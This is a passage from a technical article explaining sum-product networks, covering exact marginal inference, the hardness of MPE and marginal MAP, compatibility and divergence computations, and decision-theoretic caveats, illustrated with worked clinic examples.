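# Sum-product networks: structure learning, exact inference and the case for safety-relevant use

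## What a sum-product network is and what problem it addresses

A sum-product network (SPN) is a probability model in the form of a graph. The nodes at the bottom are simple distributions, usually over one variable each. Above them, some nodes multiply and others take weighted sums, until a single node at the top gives the probability of all the variables together. *Sum-Product Networks* (Poon and Domingos, 2011) introduced the model as a kind of deep network that could be learned from data. Since about 2020, most work on SPNs has used the broader name "probabilistic circuits".

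SPNs are designed for exact calculation. Many probability models can describe a complicated situation but cannot be used to compute the probability of one event given another in a reasonable time. An SPN whose graph meets two conditions allows this in time proportional to its number of edges. "Exact" here means that the answer follows from the model without approximation, apart from rounding, so it can still be wrong about the world. In *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, Peharz (2026) warns that every inference drawn from a model is worthless if the model departs too far from reality.

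### Joint distributions and queries

A joint distribution assigns a probability to every combination of values of a set of variables. Suppose a clinic records whether each patient has a certain infection, has a fever, and tests positive on a rapid test. These three yes-or-no variables have eight possible combinations of values, so their joint distribution can be written as a table of eight rows.

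| Infection | Fever | Test | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | positive | 0.0720 |
| yes | yes | negative | 0.0080 |
| yes | no | positive | 0.0180 |
| yes | no | negative | 0.0020 |
| no | yes | positive | 0.0045 |
| no | yes | negative | 0.0855 |
| no | no | positive | 0.0405 |
| no | no | negative | 0.7695 |

A query is a question about such a distribution. The easiest kind fixes every variable. For example, the second row gives the probability that a patient is infected, has a fever and tests negative as 0.008. A marginal fixes some variables and sums out the rest. The probability of a positive test, regardless of infection or fever, is 0.072 + 0.018 + 0.0045 + 0.0405 = 0.135. A conditional probability is a ratio of two marginals. Infected patients account for 0.090 of that 0.135, so the probability of infection given a positive test is 0.090/0.135, or about 0.67.

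If a patient has a fever and nobody has run the test, the same table gives 0.080/0.170, or about 0.47. This calculation doesn't require choosing input and output variables in advance or guessing the missing test result. In *Probabilistic Circuits*, Choi, Vergari and Van den Broeck (2020) group queries like these into classes and call a model tractable for a class if it can answer every query in that class exactly, in time polynomial in the model's size. A model may therefore be tractable for one class but not for another.

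### Why the sums grow out of reach

Each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of rows in the table, so n variables require 2^n rows, and a sum over all the variables has 2^n terms. For 50 variables, that is about 1.1 × 10^15 terms, which would take a machine 13 days to add at a billion additions per second. The sum for 100 variables would take about 40 trillion years, and no computer could store the table.

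A well-known way to reduce this storage is a Bayesian network, a graph with one node per variable, in which each variable has a small table of its probabilities given its parents. In the clinic, infection influences both fever and the test result, so five numbers are enough: a 0.1 chance of infection, a 0.8 chance of fever with it and 0.1 without, and a 0.9 chance of a positive test with it and 0.05 without. Multiplying the matching probabilities gives any row of the full table. For example, the probability of infection, fever and a positive test is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.072. According to *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard*, in many cases of interest the size of the description falls from exponential in the number of variables to linear.

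A Bayesian network can describe a distribution compactly and still make its probabilities hard to compute. Cooper proved in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* (1990) that inference in general Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The reason is that a network can encode any logical formula. Each of the formula's n inputs becomes a fair coin toss, and further variables compute the formula from them with certainty, one small step at a time. The probability that the last variable is true then equals the number of input combinations that satisfy the formula divided by 2^n, so anyone who can compute that marginal can count the formula's solutions. For this reason Choi and colleagues list computing marginals in Bayesian networks as #P-complete,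 the standard label for counting problems of that difficulty. Dagum and Luby showed in 1993 that approximating the probabilities is also NP-hard.

These statements are about the worst case, and the clinic's network is an easy case. The difficulty depends largely on treewidth, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree. The running time of the standard exact methods grows exponentially with treewidth, and memory use seems to as well. In *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference*, Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout (2022) conclude, assuming a conjecture holds, that deterministic algorithms need space exponential in the treewidth. In practice, networks learned from data seldom stay close to trees unless someone constrains them to.

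### Three kinds of node

An enormous sum takes little computation if it can be factored using the distributive law. For example, ac + ad + bc + bd takes seven operations, but the equivalent (a + b)(c + d) takes three. With n such brackets, the expanded form has 2^n terms, while the factored form needs only n additions and n − 1 multiplications. Inference in a Bayesian network amounts to searching for such a factored form, which may not exist. Poon and Domingos instead proposed learning a model that is in factored form from the start.

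An SPN has three kinds of node. A **leaf** holds a simple distribution over one variable, such as a coin toss or a bell curve. It outputs the probability (or density) of the variable's observed value, or 1 if the variable is unobserved, because the probabilities of all its values add up to 1. A **product node** multiplies its children's outputs, which treats their variables as independent. A **sum node** takes a weighted average of its children's outputs, with non-negative weights that normally add up to 1. It acts like an unobserved (latent) variable that selects one child at random, with the weights as probabilities. Several parents may share a child, but the edges never form a cycle. The output of the topmost node, the root, is the network's output.

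The clinic's model can be written as a sum-product network whose root is a sum node with weights 0.1 and 0.9. The root's first child multiplies three leaves, which are an infection leaf that is 1 for infected patients and 0 for others, a fever leaf with probability 0.8 and a test leaf with probability 0.9. The second child does the same for uninfected patients, with fever and test probabilities of 0.1 and 0.05. To compute the probability of a positive test, we set the infection and fever leaves to 1, and the root returns 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135, as before. If the clinic recorded fifty findings, each dependent only on the infection, the network would have 104 edges, while the table would have 2^51 rows.

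Setting unobserved leaves to 1 gives the right sum only if the graph obeys two rules. Both concern a node's scope, the set of variables described by the part of the network below it. An SPN is smooth if all children of each sum node have the same scope (the 2011 paper calls this "complete"), and decomposable if the children of each product node share no variables. The survey *Sum-product networks* (París, Sánchez-Cauce and Díez, 2020) gives a small example of each rule being broken.

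To see why smoothness is needed, take a sum node with weights 0.6 and 0.4 over two fair coins, where the first leaf describes only V1 and the second only V2. With V2 unobserved, the network returns 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7 for V1 = heads, and the same for V1 = tails. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.4 because the second leaf contributes its full 0.4 to both outcomes.

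A product node over two leaves that both describe the same fair coin violates decomposability. It assigns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to heads and the same to tails, for a total of 0.5. But when the coin is unobserved, both leaves output 1, so the network also outputs 1. One pass through the graph no longer equals the sum over the outcomes, and a user could not tell this from the output.

The 2011 paper used a weaker condition than decomposability, called "consistency". It only forbade a product node from combining a variable's positive indicator (1 when the variable is true) in one child with its negative indicator in another. París and colleagues judge that the extra freedom has no practical use, and later work has mostly dropped it. When both rules hold, every node computes a proper distribution over its own scope, and a sum over unobserved variables passes down through the graph to the leaves. The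 proof is given with the account of harder queries.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Poon and Domingos illustrate their definition with two binary variables, X1 and X2, and a root sum node over three products. Each product multiplies one leaf for X1 by one leaf for X2.

| Component | Root weight | P(X1=1) | P(X2=1) | Weight × P(X1=1) | Weight × both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.090 |
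| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.054 |
| Total | 1.0 | | | 0.69 | 0.168 |

The graph is smooth because all three products describe X1 and X2, and decomposable because each product has one leaf per variable. For P(X1=1, X2=1), every leaf outputs the probability of a 1, and the root adds the last column to get 0.168. For P(X1=1), the X2 leaves output 1, and the root returns 0.69. P(X2=1 | X1=1) is the ratio of the two, 0.168/0.69, or about 0.243. This calculation takes two upward passes, even in a network with a million edges.

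Without any evidence, P(X2=1) is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.25. Observing X1=1 lowers this probability slightly, even though X1 and X2 are independent inside every component, because it changes the weights at the root. Component 3 gives X1=1 a probability of 0.9, so its weight rises from 0.3 to 0.27/0.69, or 0.39, while the weight of component 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.43. Component 1 is the only one in which X2=1 has a probability above 0.2, so X2=1 becomes less likely. Peharz derives the general rule that conditioning a mixture produces another mixture, with new weights, of the conditioned components. A model built from product nodes can thus represent dependent variables, even though each product node combines independent parts.

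With a single sum node, the example is an ordinary mixture model. With more layers, an SPN can represent far more mixture components than it stores weights. If a product node has ten sum nodes as children, each with two children of its own, multiplying out gives 2^10 = 1,024 components, but the graph stores only twenty weights. Poon and Domingos therefore describe an SPN as a compact way to write a mixture with exponentially many components.

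### From a polynomial to a family of circuits

The trick of setting unobserved leaves to 1 is older than SPNs. It comes from Darwiche, in *A Differential Approach to Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2000, posted online in 2013), who turned a probability table into a polynomial. Each row contributes its probability multiplied by an indicator for each value in the row. For the example above the result is

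0.168·x1·x2 + 0.522·x1·x̄2 + 0.082·x̄1·x2 + 0.228·x̄1·x̄2,

where x1 stands for "X1 is 1" and x̄1 for "X1 is 0". To find the probability of some evidence, one sets the indicators that agree with it to 1 and the others to 0. Evidence X1=1 sets x̄1 to 0 and the remaining three to 1, which leaves 0.168 + 0.522 = 0.69. Written out in full, this "network polynomial" is as long as the table. Darwiche showed how to compile a Bayesian network into a factored version, in time linear in the number of variables and exponential only in the width of the order in which the method eliminates them. Compiled versions go by the name of arithmetic circuits. *Polynomial Semantics of Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (2024) adds that the method does not depend on the circuit's layout: any circuit that computes a network polynomial yields marginals in time linear in its size.

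Darwiche used circuits to run existing Bayesian networks. Lowd and Domingos moved towards learning circuits directly in *Learning Arithmetic Circuits* (2008), but Poon and Domingos later described their algorithm as still a Bayesian-network learner, with a penalty on the size of the resulting circuit. The 2011 paper treated the circuit as the model itself. Unlike sum-product networks, arithmetic circuits must be deterministic as well as smooth and decomposable. In a deterministic circuit, at most one child of each sum node is non-zero for any full input. The clinic's network is deterministic because a patient is either infected or not, but the three-component network is not, since all three products are positive at X1=1, X2=1. París and colleagues note that dropping this requirement lets some distributions fit into exponentially smaller networks, but it makes the most probable setting of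 the variables much harder to find.

Converting a Bayesian network into an SPN does not remove the difficulty of inference, because the conversion can create exponentially many edges. But the size of an SPN is known before inference is run, and a learning algorithm can limit it. París and colleagues also list drawbacks of SPNs. In a Bayesian network, each node stands for a variable, and the links may express causes that an expert can supply or dispute. The nodes of an SPN stand for probability functions instead, and as of their survey nobody could build an SPN from causal knowledge. Independences are also harder to read off an SPN's graph.

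By 2020 the same idea had many names, including cutset networks, AND/OR search spaces and probabilistic sentential decision diagrams. Choi and colleagues proposed "probabilistic circuits" as the common term and defined each older model by its structural properties. In their scheme, an SPN is a probabilistic circuit that is smooth and decomposable but need not be deterministic.

### Models that generate or score without answering queries

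Most of the well-known generative models of the past decade also represent a joint distribution, at least implicitly, but they differ in what a user can compute with them. The table is based on Peharz's survey of the alternatives.

| Model | How it works | Probability of a complete input | Arbitrary marginals and conditionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | predicts each variable from the ones before it | exact | hard |
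| Variational autoencoder | turns a random code into data with a neural network | lower bound only | hard |
| Generative adversarial network | learns to produce samples that a second network cannot tell from data | generally unavailable | hard |
| Normalizing flow | reshapes a simple distribution through reversible steps | exact | hard |
| Diffusion model | removes noise step by step | usually not exact | approximate |
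| Smooth, decomposable SPN | mixes and multiplies simple distributions | exact | exact, in linear time |

All of them can produce samples; an SPN does it by starting from the root and choosing one child at random at each sum node. They differ in the last column. An autoregressive text model gives the probability of the next word directly, but computing the probability of the first word given only the tenth requires a sum over every possible filling of the eight words between. Princeton LIPS's *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, a post from a machine-learning group, points out that under reasonable assumptions some distributions allow fast sampling although no efficient method can compute their probabilities. An ordinary neural classifier is even more limited, because it learns the probability of a label given all the features and offers no sound way to predict one feature from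 the others.

Poon and Domingos chose a test that depends on this difference. They hid half of each image in Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 categories, and had each model fill in the rest. With the left half hidden, the SPNs had a mean squared error of 3,551 per pixel, against 4,234 for principal component analysis (a standard linear method), 4,887 for copying from the most similar training image and 9,043 for a deep Boltzmann machine, then a leading type of deep network. The SPN completed an image in less than a second. They wrote that estimating marginals in the Boltzmann machine could take minutes or hours of repeated sampling, with no guarantee on the result. The SPN's completions often looked blocky, and the 2011 methods it was compared with are long out of date, so the experiment supports the claim about queries better than any claim about image quality.

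Other models also give exact answers. Choi and colleagues trace tractable models back to the 1960s, including the hidden Markov model and the Kalman filter, which engineers still use to track moving objects. Those models are fast because they are simple. SPNs were an attempt to keep inference exact and tractable while representing much richer distributions. *Building Expressive and Tractable Probabilistic Generative Models* (Sidheekh and Natarajan, 2024) finds that probabilistic circuits, the broader class that includes SPNs, still have difficulty capturing dependencies as data grow more complex and high-dimensional.

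## Which questions can be answered exactly and which stay hard

Smoothness and decomposability are enough to compute exact marginals and conditionals. Some other common questions, such as which combination of values is most probable or how far apart two distributions are, each require a further restriction on the graph. Without it, computing the exact answer is NP-hard or worse.

### Why one upward pass gives any marginal

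Let y be the values of the observed variables and z the values of the rest. Given a complete input, a node N outputs N(y, z), which depends only on the variables in its scope. Setting every unobserved leaf to 1 makes each node output its marginal, Σ_z N(y, z). This follows by induction from the leaves upwards, because it holds for the leaves and for any node whose children satisfy it.

A leaf over an observed variable has nothing to sum. A leaf over an unobserved variable should output the total of its probabilities, which is 1. At a sum node with weights w_i and children N_i, the two sums can change places:

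Σ_z Σ_i w_i · N_i(y, z) = Σ_i w_i · Σ_z N_i(y, z)

Smoothness gives every child the same unobserved variables, so each inner sum on the right is the marginal that the child already outputs.

At a product node with children N1 and N2, decomposability splits z into two parts, z1 and z2, with no variable in common. Each sum then skips the factor that does not depend on it:

Σ_z1 Σ_z2 N1(y1, z1) · N2(y2, z2) = (Σ_z1 N1(y1, z1)) · (Σ_z2 N2(y2, z2))

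The two brackets are again the children's outputs. Since the graph has no cycles, applying the argument upward eventually reaches the root. For continuous variables, integrals replace the sums and every step stays the same. The computation uses each edge once, so it takes time linear in the number of edges.

A leaf can cover several variables. Peharz points out that a network inherits its tractability from its leaves, so a leaf can use any distribution whose marginals are easy to compute. A multivariate Gaussian qualifies, because dropping a variable only means deleting its entries from the mean and the covariance matrix. The proof also covers evidence that limits a variable to a range, such as a temperature above 38 degrees. The leaf then outputs the probability of that range. The proof does not cover evidence that ties variables together, such as "the first reading is higher than the second",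 because this cannot be evaluated within a single leaf.

Poon and Domingos proved their version by multiplying the whole network out into a polynomial. They also showed that a network can violate both of their conditions and still give correct marginals. In their example, ½·x1·x2·x̄2 + ½·x1, the errors from the two violations cancel. But both conditions must hold if every node, not just the root, is to compute correct marginals.

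A conditional probability is a ratio of two marginals, so computing it takes two upward passes. When many questions share the same evidence, building a new network for the conditional distribution is more convenient. Peharz shows that this network can keep the original graph. Each sum node's weight w_i becomes w_i · N_i(evidence), rescaled so that the new weights add up to 1, and each leaf over an observed variable becomes the constant 1. The new network is also smooth and decomposable, so one can sample from it or condition it again.

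His example is a patient with electrodes for twenty EEG channels, two of which have dropped out. The network computes the distribution of the patient's cerebral blood flow from the other eighteen. The calculation is exact, but he notes in a footnote that it assumes the sensor failure carries no further information about the blood flow once the remaining readings are known. If it does, the model has to include the reason for the failure.

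Means and covariances also need only one upward pass, with vectors or matrices in place of single numbers. The mean at a sum node is the weighted average of its children's means, and a product node joins its children's means into one vector. The covariance at a sum node is the weighted average of its children's covariances plus a term for the spread of their means. In the clinic's network, fever and test result are independent within each of the two components, so the first term of their covariance is zero. The second is 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.17) × (0.9 − 0.135) + 0.9 × (0.1 − 0.17) × (0.05 − 0.135), or about 0.054, which matches the value from the full table.

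### A downward pass for all the posteriors

A doctor with one test result may want the updated probability of every other finding. With fifty findings, separate upward passes would repeat nearly the same work fifty times. A single downward pass can replace them by computing, for each node, how fast the root's output would change if that node's output changed (the derivative).

The root's derivative is 1. A child of a sum node receives the parent's derivative times the weight on the edge. A child of a product node receives the parent's derivative times the outputs of its siblings. If a node has several parents, its derivative is the sum of their contributions. This is the backpropagation that neural networks use in training, and it takes about as much computation as the upward pass.

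Every term of the network polynomial contains exactly one indicator for each variable, so the root's output is linear in the indicator for "X is x". The derivative with respect to that indicator is therefore the joint probability of X = x and all the evidence about the other variables.

In the clinic's network with a positive test, the upward pass gives 0.9 at the infected product, 0.05 at the uninfected product and 0.135 at the root. The downward pass gives derivatives of 0.1 and 0.9 at the two products. The derivatives at the infection leaves are then 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, so the probability of infection is 0.09/0.135, or 0.67. The fever leaves have the same two derivatives, so the probability of fever is (0.09 × 0.8 + 0.045 × 0.1)/0.135, or 0.57.

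The test leaves receive 0.1 and 0.9. Weighting the chances of a negative result by these values gives 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.865, the probability of a negative test. The doctor can therefore also learn from the same pass how probable the evidence would have been if any one observation had been different. Peharz, Gens and colleagues (2016) call this "modified evidence" in *On the Latent Variable Interpretation in Sum-Product Networks* and note that second derivatives do the same for pairs of variables.

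### Sum nodes as latent variables

The downward pass also gives the posterior of the latent variable behind each sum node. The probability that the selection reaches a given sum node and then picks child i is

w_i × (derivative at the sum node) × (output of child i) / (output of the root).

In the clinic's network this is 0.1 × 1 × 0.9/0.135, which again gives a 0.67 chance of infection. The 2011 paper left the child's output out of the formula. Without it, the posterior is always proportional to the weights, so the clinic's answer would be 0.1 whatever the test result. Peharz and colleagues, including Domingos, pointed out that a training procedure based on that version would never change the weights.

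They also found a gap in the interpretation itself. Poon and Domingos attached an indicator to each child of a sum node so that they could treat its latent variable as an ordinary one. Suppose the root chooses between two branches and only the first contains a second sum node, S. Adding indicators for S enlarges the scope of the first branch but not the second, so the root is no longer smooth. The model also doesn't specify how S's latent variable behaves when the root picks the second branch.

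The repair, which Peharz and colleagues call augmentation, adds a "twin" of S to the second branch: a sum node over the same indicators with its own weights. When the latent variable is unobserved, the twin outputs 1, so the distribution of the original variables does not change. The augmented network is smooth and decomposable, and its size is at most quadratic in that of the original. It is mainly a tool for proofs, and most users never need to build it.

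### The most probable explanation

The most probable explanation (MPE) is the most probable setting of all the unobserved variables, given the evidence. A doctor might want the most likely combination of a patient's unobserved conditions, or an image model might fill in the hidden half of a photograph with the most likely pixels.

The standard method for finding the most probable explanation (MPE) replaces each sum node with a maximum node. In the upward pass, each maximum node outputs the largest weighted value among its children, and each leaf outputs the highest probability it gives to any value the evidence allows. The downward pass follows the selected child of each maximum node and all the children of each product node, and collects the most probable allowed value at each leaf it reaches. Poon and Domingos wrote that this finds the MPE in any decomposable network when the latent variables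 are counted among the variables to be set. They and others then applied the method to ordinary networks, discarded the latent states and used the remaining values as an approximate answer for the model variables.

Replacing sum nodes with maximum nodes can give the wrong most probable explanation (MPE), even in a network with one variable and one sum node. Suppose the sum node has three children. One leaf, with weight 0.4, puts all its probability on x = 1, and two leaves, with weight 0.3 each, put all of theirs on x = 0. The probability of x = 0 is 0.6, so the MPE is x = 0. The maximum node picks the largest weight, 0.4, and returns x = 1. The error can be much larger if there are more leaves. With one leaf of weight 0.02 for x = 1 and 98 leaves of weight 0.01 each for x = 0, the method still returns x = 1, which has a probability of 2%.

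Nobody would build either network, because merging the duplicate leaves fixes the problem. In a realistic network, the children overlap only partly and over many variables, so they can't be merged this way.

Peharz and colleagues proved that the method is correct for deterministic networks, which they call "selective". With at most one non-zero term, each sum equals its largest term, and the maximisation can move inside:

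max_x Σ_i w_i · N_i(x) = max_x max_i w_i · N_i(x) = max_i w_i · max_x N_i(x)

The children of a decomposable product node share no variables, so combining the best setting for each child gives the best overall setting. In the example above, the first equality fails because two children are non-zero at x = 0.

An augmented network is always deterministic, because a full input includes the states of the latent variables, which allow only one child of each sum node to be nonzero. The method therefore finds the most probable joint setting of model and latent variables. In the small example, this is x = 1 and the first child, with probability 0.4. That result is weak evidence of which x is most probable once the latent variable is summed out.

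Running the method on the original network introduces another distortion. Peharz and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to using an augmented network in which every twin puts all its weight on one state. A branch then loses probability at each of its sum nodes, so the method favours branches with few of them, which they called "low-depth bias". Giving the twins uniform weights removes this advantage but may penalise those branches instead.

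They also measured how often the shortcut fails to find the most probable explanation (MPE). They generated networks over 4, 9 and 16 yes-or-no variables, drew 100 sets of random weights in each of three ways, and found the true MPE by exhaustive search.

- With 4 variables, the usual method found a true MPE in 52 to 72 of the 100 networks.
- With 9 variables, it did so in 6 to 32.
- With 16 variables, it did so in 1 to 5, and its answers were typically about half as probable as the best.

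The method succeeded every time on the augmented networks, with matching twin weights. The weights were random rather than learned and the networks resembled one another, so Peharz and colleagues advised caution in using these figures to judge the method as an approximation. The figures do show that the failure also occurs outside contrived cases.

### How hard the maximisation is

No efficient method can close this gap in general unless P = NP. *Approximation Complexity of Maximum A Posteriori Inference in Sum-Product Networks* (Conaty, Mauá and de Campos, 2017) proves that finding the MPE is NP-hard even in trees of height two, which are mixtures of independent variables. The proof is a reduction from the maximum independent set problem, which is to find the largest group of points in a graph with no two joined by a line.

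One construction of this kind gives each point of a graph a yes-or-no variable and a mixture component. The component for point v sets v to 1 and its neighbours to 0, and treats the remaining points as fair coins. Its weight doubles with each fair coin, so every component compatible with an input adds the same amount to that input's probability. The probability is therefore proportional to the number of points set to 1 whose neighbours are all 0, and it is highest when the points set to 1 form a largest independent set.

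For three points in a row, a–b–c, the components have weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Choosing a and c together has probability 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4, while choosing a, b or c alone has probability 0.2. Replacing the sum with a maximum leaves all three components tied at 0.2, so the method may return b alone, which is half as probable as the best answer.

In height-two networks, the approximation error is bounded. The probability of an input is a sum with one term per component, so the largest term is at least the total divided by the number of components. Conaty and colleagues showed that no efficient algorithm can do much better than this linear factor. But in trees of height three, it is NP-hard even to come within a factor of 2^f(n) of the best probability, where n is the input size and f is any function that grows more slowly than n. The usual maximum method always comes within 2^(cn)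 for some constant c below 1. This guarantee is close to the best possible, but it is nearly worthless in practice. Conaty and colleagues also gave a simple algorithm that never does worse than the usual one and can do much better.

*Maximum A Posteriori Inference in Sum-Product Networks* (2017) proves a similar limit by converting tree-shaped Bayesian networks into SPNs of proportional size. For any fixed δ below 1, it is NP-hard to approximate the maximum probability within a factor of 2^(size^δ). With δ = 0.5 and a size of 10,000, that factor is 2^100. These are worst-case results, and a particular learned network may be much easier. But users of non-deterministic networks have no general guarantee that the setting they get is nearly as probable as the best one.

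Marginal MAP is the problem of finding the most probable setting of some variables after summing out the others. Choi and colleagues give the example of a commuter in Los Angeles who asks what time of day a traffic jam is most likely on the way to work. Answering this requires summing out the weather and the state of all other streets, then maximising over time.

Finding the hour when a route is most likely to have a jam is manageable if the model divides time into hours, because there are only 24 candidates. The event "at least one street on the route is jammed" is the complement of "no street is jammed", so its probability for each hour can be computed from marginals alone. The problem becomes hard when there are many variables to maximise over, because the number of candidate settings grows exponentially with the number of variables.

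Summing variables out of an SPN leaves another SPN of no greater size, so marginal MAP on one network is the MPE problem on another. The hardness results above therefore apply to both problems for SPNs in general. In deterministic networks, the guarantee for the MPE method may not extend to marginal MAP, because summing out variables can destroy determinism. The clinic's network is deterministic only because infection status separates the root's two children. Once that variable is summed out, both children are non-zero for every combination of fever and test result, so the guarantee no longer holds.

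Marginal MAP becomes tractable under a stronger condition called marginal determinism, which is defined for a particular set of variables to maximise over. Every setting of those variables alone must leave at most one non-zero child at each sum node whose scope includes any of them. The clinic's network meets this condition for infection and fever together, but not for fever and test result. A user therefore has to know in advance which variables the maximisation will cover, whereas a smooth, decomposable network gives marginals for any set.

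*Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models* (2023) used a form of this condition to analyse queries that mix sums and maximisations at several points. *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits* (2024) reduced marginal MAP and several logical queries to the same few operations, which in some cases gave better bounds on running time.

### Products, expectations and divergences

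Some questions involve two functions at once, such as how different two models of the same patients are, or what a classifier would predict on average if half of its inputs were missing. *A Compositional Atlas of Tractable Circuit Operations for Probabilistic Inference* (Vergari, Choi and colleagues, 2021) treats such questions as chains of simple operations on circuits. Each operation takes circuits as input and produces another circuit, and the last step is a sum or integral over the result. If every intermediate circuit is small, smooth and decomposable, the question is tractable.

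The basic case is multiplying two networks, p and q, over the same variables to compute Σ_x p(x)·q(x), the probability that independent draws from the two models coincide. The product of two sum nodes expands into one term for each pair of children. The algorithm can multiply two product nodes only if they divide their variables in the same way. It then multiplies their matching children recursively.

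Two sum-product networks, p and q, are compatible if their product nodes split the variables in matching ways throughout. An algorithm can then multiply the networks by pairing matching children, and the resulting circuit's size is at most the size of p times the size of q. If p separates X1 from X2 and X3, while q separates X2 from X1 and X3, the algorithm has no matching children to multiply.

In a structured-decomposable network, every product node splits its variables according to one fixed binary tree, called a vtree. Any two networks built on the same vtree are compatible. Vergari and colleagues proved that multiplying networks is #P-hard without compatibility, even when each network is deterministic and has its own vtree.

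The proof starts with a logical formula made of clauses and gives each clause its own copy of every variable. The first network outputs 1 when all copies of each variable agree, and it groups the copies by variable. The second outputs 1 when every clause is satisfied, and it groups the copies by clause. Both networks are small, and their product is 1 exactly on the solutions of the formula, so summing the product over all inputs would count the solutions.

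A few models are compatible with every smooth, decomposable network. Vergari and colleagues call them "omni-compatible" and show that they are mixtures of fully independent variables. An additive ensemble of decision trees, a common predictor for tabular data, can take this form. Any SPN can therefore compute the ensemble's exact average prediction over its missing inputs, a calculation that some checks of fairness and robustness also use. A more complicated function, such as the truth of a general logical formula, needs a circuit compatible with the network.

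Exact computation of quantities that involve logarithms, such as entropy, requires determinism. Entropy is the average of −log p(x) and measures how spread out a distribution is. At a product node, the logarithm splits into a sum of logarithms. At a sum node, it simplifies only if a single term is non-zero, in which case it is log w_i + log N_i(x). The clinic's network is deterministic, so its entropy is a sum of terms that can be computed separately. Infection status contributes 0.469 bits. The two findings have an entropy of 1.191 bits for the infected tenth of patients and 0.755 bits for the rest, which contribute 0.119 and 0.680 bits when weighted by 0.1 and 0.9. The total is about 1.27 bits.

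The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q, a standard measure of how badly q fits data from p, is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) under p. Computing it takes a quotient, a logarithm, a product and a sum, and the known algorithm needs networks that are both compatible and deterministic. The Cauchy–Schwarz divergence, another measure of difference, needs only compatibility, because its logarithms apply to single numbers after the summation.

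The table lists sufficient conditions. Every row assumes a smooth, decomposable network with simple leaves. The last column gives the difficulty when the condition in the second column does not hold.

| Query | Further property required | Cost | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any marginal | none | one upward pass | |
| Any conditional | none | two upward passes | |
| All single-variable posteriors | none | one upward and one downward pass | |
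| Means and covariances | none | one upward pass with vectors or matrices | |
| MPE | deterministic | one upward pass, then backtracking | NP-hard, even to approximate |
| Marginal MAP | marginally deterministic for the maximised variables | linear in network size | NP-hard, even to approximate |
| Entropy | deterministic | linear in network size | coNP-hard |
| Sum of the product p·q | compatible | size of p × size of q | #P-hard |
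| KL divergence | compatible and deterministic | size of p × size of q | #P-hard |

The extra properties can be difficult to preserve. Averaging two SPNs often improves the fit and only requires adding a sum node above them. But the children of that node usually overlap in support, so the average of two deterministic networks is generally not deterministic. Vergari and colleagues note that rewriting it as a deterministic network is NP-hard. The average still gives exact marginals, but it loses the guarantees for entropy and the MPE.

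The product of two networks can be much smaller than the bound of "size of p × size of q", which is 10^12 for two networks with a million edges each. When Vergari and colleagues tested their operations on deterministic, structured-decomposable networks learned from 20 benchmark datasets, the product circuits were only slightly larger than the bigger of the two inputs, because most pairs of children never overlap and so drop out. Computing the KL divergence took between 0.35 and 65 seconds across the seven datasets in their main results. The slowest case, a set of DNA sequences, produced a circuit with more than three million edges. An existing program written specially for the KL divergence took 220 seconds on that dataset but was faster on the other six. All of these networks had the required properties by design, so the timings are not evidence about networks that lack them.

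### When the exact mode is the wrong answer

Even a correctly computed MPE can be a poor basis for a decision. Peharz gives an example with one continuous variable, whose density is

p(y) = 0.999 · N(−10, 2) + 0.001 · N(9, 0.0005),

where N(m, s) is a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. This is an SPN with one sum node and two leaves. The first bell curve holds 99.9% of the probability but is wide, so the density at −10 is only about 0.2. The second holds 0.1% and is extremely narrow, so the density at 9 is about 0.8. The mode, and therefore the MPE, is at 9, in a region that the variable almost never visits.

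The mode, 9, is the best guess if a guess counts as correct only when it is within about 0.0025 of the true value. With any wider margin, −10 is better, and for most purposes −10 is close enough when the true value is −10.13.

Decision theory makes the purpose explicit through a loss function, which measures how bad each error would be, and the best decision has the smallest expected loss. The best guess is the mean, −9.981, if the loss is the squared error, and the median, about −9.9975, if it is the absolute error. The choice of loss also matters because moving the narrow bell curve from 9 to 9,000 shifts the mean to −0.99, far from nearly all the probability, but leaves the median practically unchanged.

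The same problem arises with yes-or-no variables. For a patient with a fever and no test result, the clinic's model gives a 47% chance of infection, but its MPE is an uninfected patient with a negative test. Suppose missing an infection has a loss of 10 and treating a healthy patient has a loss of 1. The expected loss is then 4.7 without treatment and 0.53 with it, so the doctor should treat. Treatment has the lower expected loss whenever the probability of infection is above 1 in 11. This decision requires the marginal probability of infection, which the MPE does not give.

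Peharz states three conditions under which minimising expected loss is the best anyone can do: the loss function reflects what people care about, the model matches the true distribution, and the calculation is exact. An SPN can meet the condition of exact calculation. Choosing the loss function is an ethical question when the loss includes a patient's life, and how well the model matches the true distribution depends on what a network of manageable size can represent and what it has learned from data. Peharz also advises keeping the full distribution until the last step. If the blood-flow estimate from the EEG feeds into a later diagnosis, replacing it early with a single number discards uncertainty that is relevant to the diagnosis, and the error in the final result can be arbitrarily large.

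## Which distributions fit in a network of practical size

An SPN computes marginals in time proportional to its number of edges, so the computation is fast only if the network is small. Some SPN can represent any distribution over n yes-or-no variables, because a single sum node over 2^n products can reproduce the full probability table. *On the Expressive Efficiency of Sum Product Networks* (Martens and Medabalimi, 2014) examines which distributions fit into networks whose size grows only polynomially with n. A class of models captures a family of distributions efficiently if it can represent that family with such polynomial growth.

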